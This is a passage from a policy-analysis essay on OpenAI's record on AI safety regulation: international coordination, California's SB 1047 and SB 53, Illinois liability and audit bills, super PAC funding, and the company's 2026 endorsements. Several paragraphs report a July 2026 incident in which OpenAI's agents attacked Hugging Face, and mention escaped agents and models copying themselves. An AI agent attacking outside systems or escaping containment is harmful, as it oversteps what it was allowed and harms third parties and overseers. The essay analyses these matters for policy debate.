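The case for international coordination is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. All the laboratories might be better off if they all slowed down, but each fears what happens if it slows down alone. OpenAI has managed pauses of about two weeks, but companies can't easily arrange a year-long pause between themselves, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories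 even from joint safety tests. In the June framework, OpenAI asked for legal certainty about sharing threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents, but did not mention agreements to slow down.

OpenAI has not said where the safety bars should be. A workable standard would need a threshold, someone to confirm when a laboratory had crossed it, conditions for resuming work, and a way to check that all the other laboratories had stopped too. Checking would be easiest if whole data centres shut down, since inspectors could measure their electricity use. But the companies would want to keep serving customers with the same chips, and a ban that covered only training would be much harder to verify.

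OpenAI's own schedule leaves little time for countries to coordinate. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fifteen months from now. The network of institutes took twenty months to produce its first guidance, which covered some of the simplest tests. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it is safe. Altman and Pachocki also argue that people need the help of automated researchers to make enough progress on alignment. That may be true, but it means OpenAI is building the technology it most wants the world to be able to slow down, while the world currently has no way to do so.

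OpenAI expects the United States to act first. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called national legislation "critical" for an American-led international framework, but Congress has not passed such legislation. Leaders had already discussed the framework at the G7 summit with Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea.

### Whether rivals would share anything that matters

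The obvious objection is that governments guard most closely the information that would make coordination worthwhile. A government that reports an escaped agent reveals to rivals how capable the agent is and how weak its containment was. The Trump administration will not show even its own public how it reviews new models. A report could also be a lie. State-linked hackers already use AI, and a government could conveniently excuse an intelligence operation by calling it a runaway test.

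Adversaries have nevertheless exchanged narrow kinds of information for decades. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. The following year they signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their navies warned each other of dangerous exercises and met regularly to review collisions and near collisions. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts broke down. Neither side had to reveal much about its weapons, and both feared fighting a war by mistake.

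An AI incident could create the same fear. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese cloud company in July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of agents attacking from American computers, and their government would have had to decide whether the US government was behind it. An early call from Washington could have helped, even if Beijing didn't entirely believe it. But OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the source until ten days after the attack began, and apparently no American law required it to tell the government sooner. The incident channel would be of little use if US officials didn't know what had happened, so it depends on domestic reporting rules that Congress has yet to write.

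The United States has also had less success keeping military channels open with China than it had with the Soviet Union. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be more likely to survive such a dispute if technical staff used it every month for minor incidents, as the American and Soviet navies used their regular meetings, than if both governments saved it for an emergency.

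## OpenAI's lobbying on the same safeguards

Most of the April paper's safeguards depend on laws that Congress has not passed. OpenAI has called for federal AI rules since 2023, but it has opposed or tried to narrow several bills, including one that contained versions of about half of the nine safeguards. By September 2026, it was endorsing the kind of state laws it had once opposed.

### Altman's 2023 testimony and the EU AI Act

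On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, in the hearing recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed three things:

- an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability;
- safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape;
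- audits by independent experts.

Cheddar reported that the agency could be American or global. The proposal was stricter than anything OpenAI put forward in 2026 because it would have barred the release of any model that failed the tests. But Altman said he wanted licensing for much more powerful future models, not for those of 2023.

OpenAI had taken a different position in Europe. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a white paper on the draft AI Act, which TIME published the following June. The draft Act reserved its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. eDiscovery Today (2023) quotes OpenAI as saying, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google had also argued that these duties should fall on companies that use a general model for risky purposes rather than on the companies that build it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI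 Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI succeeded on this point. The company told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported their goal of safe AI.

The argument was reasonable for GPT-3, which could do little harm until somebody built it into a product, but it works badly for models that are dangerous on their own, for example because they can find and exploit software flaws. Those are the models Altman wanted an agency to test. The EU eventually wrote separate duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports for the most powerful ones.

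Nemitz recalls that Altman also threatened to stop operating in the EU if OpenAI could not comply with the Act. Altman made the threat in the same month as his Senate testimony, but said within days that the company had no plans to leave. Nemitz also cites an investigation by two lobbying watchdogs, which found that OpenAI and four larger companies had shaped the EU's code of practice for these models. He says this made the code weaker on copyright and discrimination. The episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's sincerity on safety, because none of the April safeguards deals with either subject and the code still has some incident-reporting deadlines much shorter than California's.

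### SB 1047 beside the April paper

The strongest evidence comes from California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. The table compares the ideas in the April blueprint with the bill's final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

| April 2026 safeguard | Closest clause in SB 1047 |
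|---|---|
| Safety systems for emerging risks | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
| AI trust stack | Developers must take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it |
| Auditing regimes | An independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Containment playbooks | Developers must be able to shut down training and every copy they control, and must say when they would do so; operators of large computing clusters must be able to cut off a customer |
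| Mission-aligned governance | Named senior staff answer for compliance, and a senior officer signs a yearly statement |
| Incident reporting | A report to the attorney general within 72 hours |
| Limits on government use, public input, international network | None |

The California bill closely matches the April paper on audits and incident reports, but less closely on the other safeguards. Its shutdown clause, for example, would not have covered copies of a model outside the developer's control, which the paper's playbooks are meant to address. But its clause on computing clusters would have given California a way to stop someone from running a dangerous model on rented machines.

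SB 1047 also contained rules with no counterpart among the nine safeguards. It barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it protected whistleblowers, including those who worked for contractors. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first fine could have been $10 million, ten times the maximum in Illinois's 2026 law. Salvaggio adds that the bill's public computing cluster, CalCompute, resembles the "Right to AI" in the April paper's economic half.

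Illinois probably borrowed from SB 1047's audit clause, because the one it later passed is very similar, down to requiring a company to keep the full report for five years after withdrawing a model. But SB 1047's auditor would have looked beyond a company's own safety framework and examined whether the company took reasonable care to prevent critical harms.

The reporting clause was broader than the one in SB 53, the law California passed a year later. An incident counted if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The qualifying events included a critical failure of a developer's controls and a model acting without a user's request. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed, the company would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning that its agents were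 responsible.

### OpenAI's case against the bill

On 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should handle risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, because its agencies have the technical expertise and the resources to manage a crisis. He feared that states would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists and create a patchwork of laws. He also warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He would have left subjects such as deepfakes, hiring bias, and data centre construction to the states.

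Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That was nearly true. Kwon objected to the attorney general and a new state board enforcing the rules on weapons, but he did not say what was wrong with a yearly audit or a 72-hour report. His warning about engineers leaving was weak because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based.

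The argument for federal rules was better. Salvaggio, a critic of OpenAI, concedes that a sympathetic reader could conclude the company objected more to state action or the bill's details than to its goals. Federal agencies know more about biological weapons than California does. But Congress was not about to pass anything comparable. Kwon's letter lists three federal bills that OpenAI supported, none of which required audits or incident reports. One gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and the other two concerned research resources and education.

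Salvaggio writes that OpenAI then lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's opposition mattered. Google, Meta, many investors and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, and Newsom's main objection differed from Kwon's. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

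### Altman's 2025 testimony

OpenAI became less interested in regulation of any kind after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In January 2025 it published an "economic blueprint" for the new administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, liked several of the blueprint's practical ideas. But in *Star-Spangled AI*, the group complains that OpenAI asked for total exemption from state safety rules and conceded very little in return. The group also says OpenAI compared basic safety regulation to making cars travel below five miles per hour.

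When Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, Senator Ted Cruz asked him what would happen if America created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said that would be disastrous. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarises his answer more broadly, as saying that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Altman did not reject testing by the companies themselves. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

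Even on this narrower reading, Altman's position had changed a lot. The licence he proposed two years earlier was a form of prior approval, although he could say he never meant it to be heavy-handed. He also told Senator Maria Cantwell that the country did not need NIST to set AI standards, though it could be helpful. The other three witnesses, all industry executives, said NIST was needed for this. In 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI, part of NIST, permanent and to put it in charge of testing frontier models.

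A preference for federal rules cannot explain this testimony, because Altman was speaking to the senators who would write them.

### SB 53 and the subpoenas

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, with fewer duties than his first bill and no power to stop a release. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI had any part in removing the bill's yearly audits. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the auditing profession time to grow, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis.

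OpenAI did not campaign against SB 53 as openly as it had against SB 1047. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed a safety agreement with CAISI or joined the EU's code of practice. That would have spared OpenAI a second set of rules, and it would also have let a company satisfy state law through commitments that California had not written and could not enforce.

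The more serious complaint comes from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supported the bill. He has accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. Goldman reports that Calvin also alleges that OpenAI used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, and that it implied Musk was secretly funding Encode. In October 2025 Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about the bill.

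Kwon answered that Encode had joined the Musk case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind it. That would justify questions about Encode's funding, but it does not explain why a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure required an advocate's messages about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI researcher who later presented the April paper alongside Altman, wrote publicly at the time that "this doesn't seem great".

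### A liability shield in Illinois

Around the time of the April 2026 paper, OpenAI supported SB 3444 in Illinois. The bill would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

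Suppose a company publishes its reports but carelessly releases a model with a faulty biology classifier, and somebody uses the model to kill 200 people. Under ordinary law, the victims' families could try to prove negligence. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove recklessness, which is much harder because they would normally have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The bill would have given companies less protection for a small accident than for a catastrophe.

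Some protection may be justified, because developers might publish more if they knew nobody would use their reports against them, and a single huge verdict could bankrupt a company that had taken most of the right precautions. But publishing a report costs little compared with the liability it would have removed, and the bill did not make the protection depend on an audit of the report's accuracy.

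SB 3444 does not seem to have become law. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires yearly audits. OpenAI's rejection of "blanket safe harbors" in the June framework looks like a reversal, but OpenAI could argue that SB 3444's protection was never "blanket" because it came with conditions.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports politicians of both parties who favour the AI industry and opposes those it thinks would hold the industry back.

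The money associated with OpenAI came from Brockman and his wife Anna, not from the company. According to NOTUS, each of them gave $12.5 million in 2025, as did the investment firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Together the four supplied nearly all of the $50.3 million the super PAC raised that year. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz at $25 million each by the end of March, and the Brockmans at $25 million together, a third of the total. Goldman's article of 6 April 2026 calls Brockman the biggest donor, but filings published later that month show that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given more.

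Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, but Citation Needed, which tracks the public filings, counts $80.8 million. Part of the difference may be pledges, or money given to Build American AI, an affiliated group that does not have to name its donors.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. The super PAC and its rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores lost in June. Public First favours stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of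 its groups, so AI industry money funded both sides. Anthropic gave as a company, but OpenAI does not appear among Leading the Future's main donors.

That distinction matters legally and for judging what OpenAI has done as a company, but it is less clear in practice. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Goldman writes that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, is considered a force behind the super PAC's efforts. OpenAI now says it supports the RAISE Act, but Brockman helped pay for a campaign against the person who wrote it.

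Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million on it by 26 October and still held $34 million. Sledge also found that it had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans did badly overall that year, so the losses are weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

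By then Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to a 1 October report by Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

### OpenAI's endorsements in 2026

On 9 September Lehane published the essay *The AI policy window is open*, the clearest sign that OpenAI's position had changed. He asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws OpenAI had supported. He also endorsed four California bills: the two on auditors, the one on DNA screening, and SB 1119, which covers children's and teenagers' use of companion chatbots. That bill requires age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and independent audits.

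Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past. He wrote that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", without saying which bills he meant. The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had designated Astra a Critical cyber risk eight days earlier. But it does not address the objection to SB 1047 that Kwon made for OpenAI in 2024, that a state was the wrong body to regulate frontier models. More capable models do not make California a better regulator. Lehane's real answer is that states should "fill the vacuum" because Congress has still not acted, but Congress had not acted in 2024 either.

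OpenAI endorsed the four bills only after the legislature had passed them, which makes the endorsements less valuable. In 2024, by contrast, it sent its letter opposing SB 1047 while legislators could still amend or reject the bill. The word "supported" is also generous for SB 53, since OpenAI had tried to soften the bill's effect the year before.

However, in August OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, which would bind the company further. Its own agents had already caused an incident of the kind the extension would cover. If OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it could have endorsed the existing law without asking for more.

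In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the sponsors of the three state laws went further. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, under a pact that outsiders would verify. They made the request as OpenAI was unveiling GPT-6 Astra. In his essay, Lehane offers to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories and accepts that development may have to slow, but he does not mention the pact.

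### How observers read OpenAI's motives

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave the harshest reaction that Goldman collected when the April paper came out. He argued that such large changes would not happen without heavy political work, and that the paper therefore served as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He would have taken it more seriously if the industry had put its lobbying skill and political money behind the ideas.

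The record up to April mostly supports Leicht. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and was backing a liability shield, and its president was funding a campaign against the RAISE Act's author. But Leicht's point about political work applies better to the paper's economic proposals than to its safeguards. A wealth fund would need a new political coalition, while California's legislature had already passed a bill requiring audits and incident reports.

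Calvin thought the April paper was a real improvement and hoped it would lead OpenAI to stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". His praise carries some weight because he had good reason to distrust the company. Events have partly justified his hope. The June framework turned vague ideas into specific duties, OpenAI now accepts yearly audits under state law, and Brockman has stopped giving to the super PAC, at least for now. These changes may have other causes. The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed the company, three states had passed safety laws regardless of its views, and a single federal law would be easier for it to follow than many state ones.

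Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to lead AI policy at a UN office, took a position between the two. She called the paper a useful attempt to set the agenda and agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind. But she described the company as "the most interested party" and warned against letting it settle the debate as well as open it. Chalfant (2026) reported a broader version of this argument in *Debatable*. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, said that AI companies should be subject to regulation, not write it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replied that governments know too little about AI to write good rules without the industry's help.

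Velasco's reading fits the whole record best. OpenAI has moved furthest on rules that make it disclose information or let outsiders check its work, which cost it relatively little, and least on letting somebody else stop a release, which could cost it billions. But all three main federal proposals go beyond the June framework on that last point.

Those proposals are the best test of OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules. Lehane wrote in September that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. By early December, OpenAI does not appear to have publicly endorsed any of the three. That is weak evidence of reluctance, because one is still a discussion draft and another, the MONITOR Act, is only days old. The MONITOR Act will be the hardest for OpenAI to support because it requires approval. Altman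 proposed much the same requirement to a Senate committee in 2023, but in 2025 he told another that a heavy-handed version would be disastrous.
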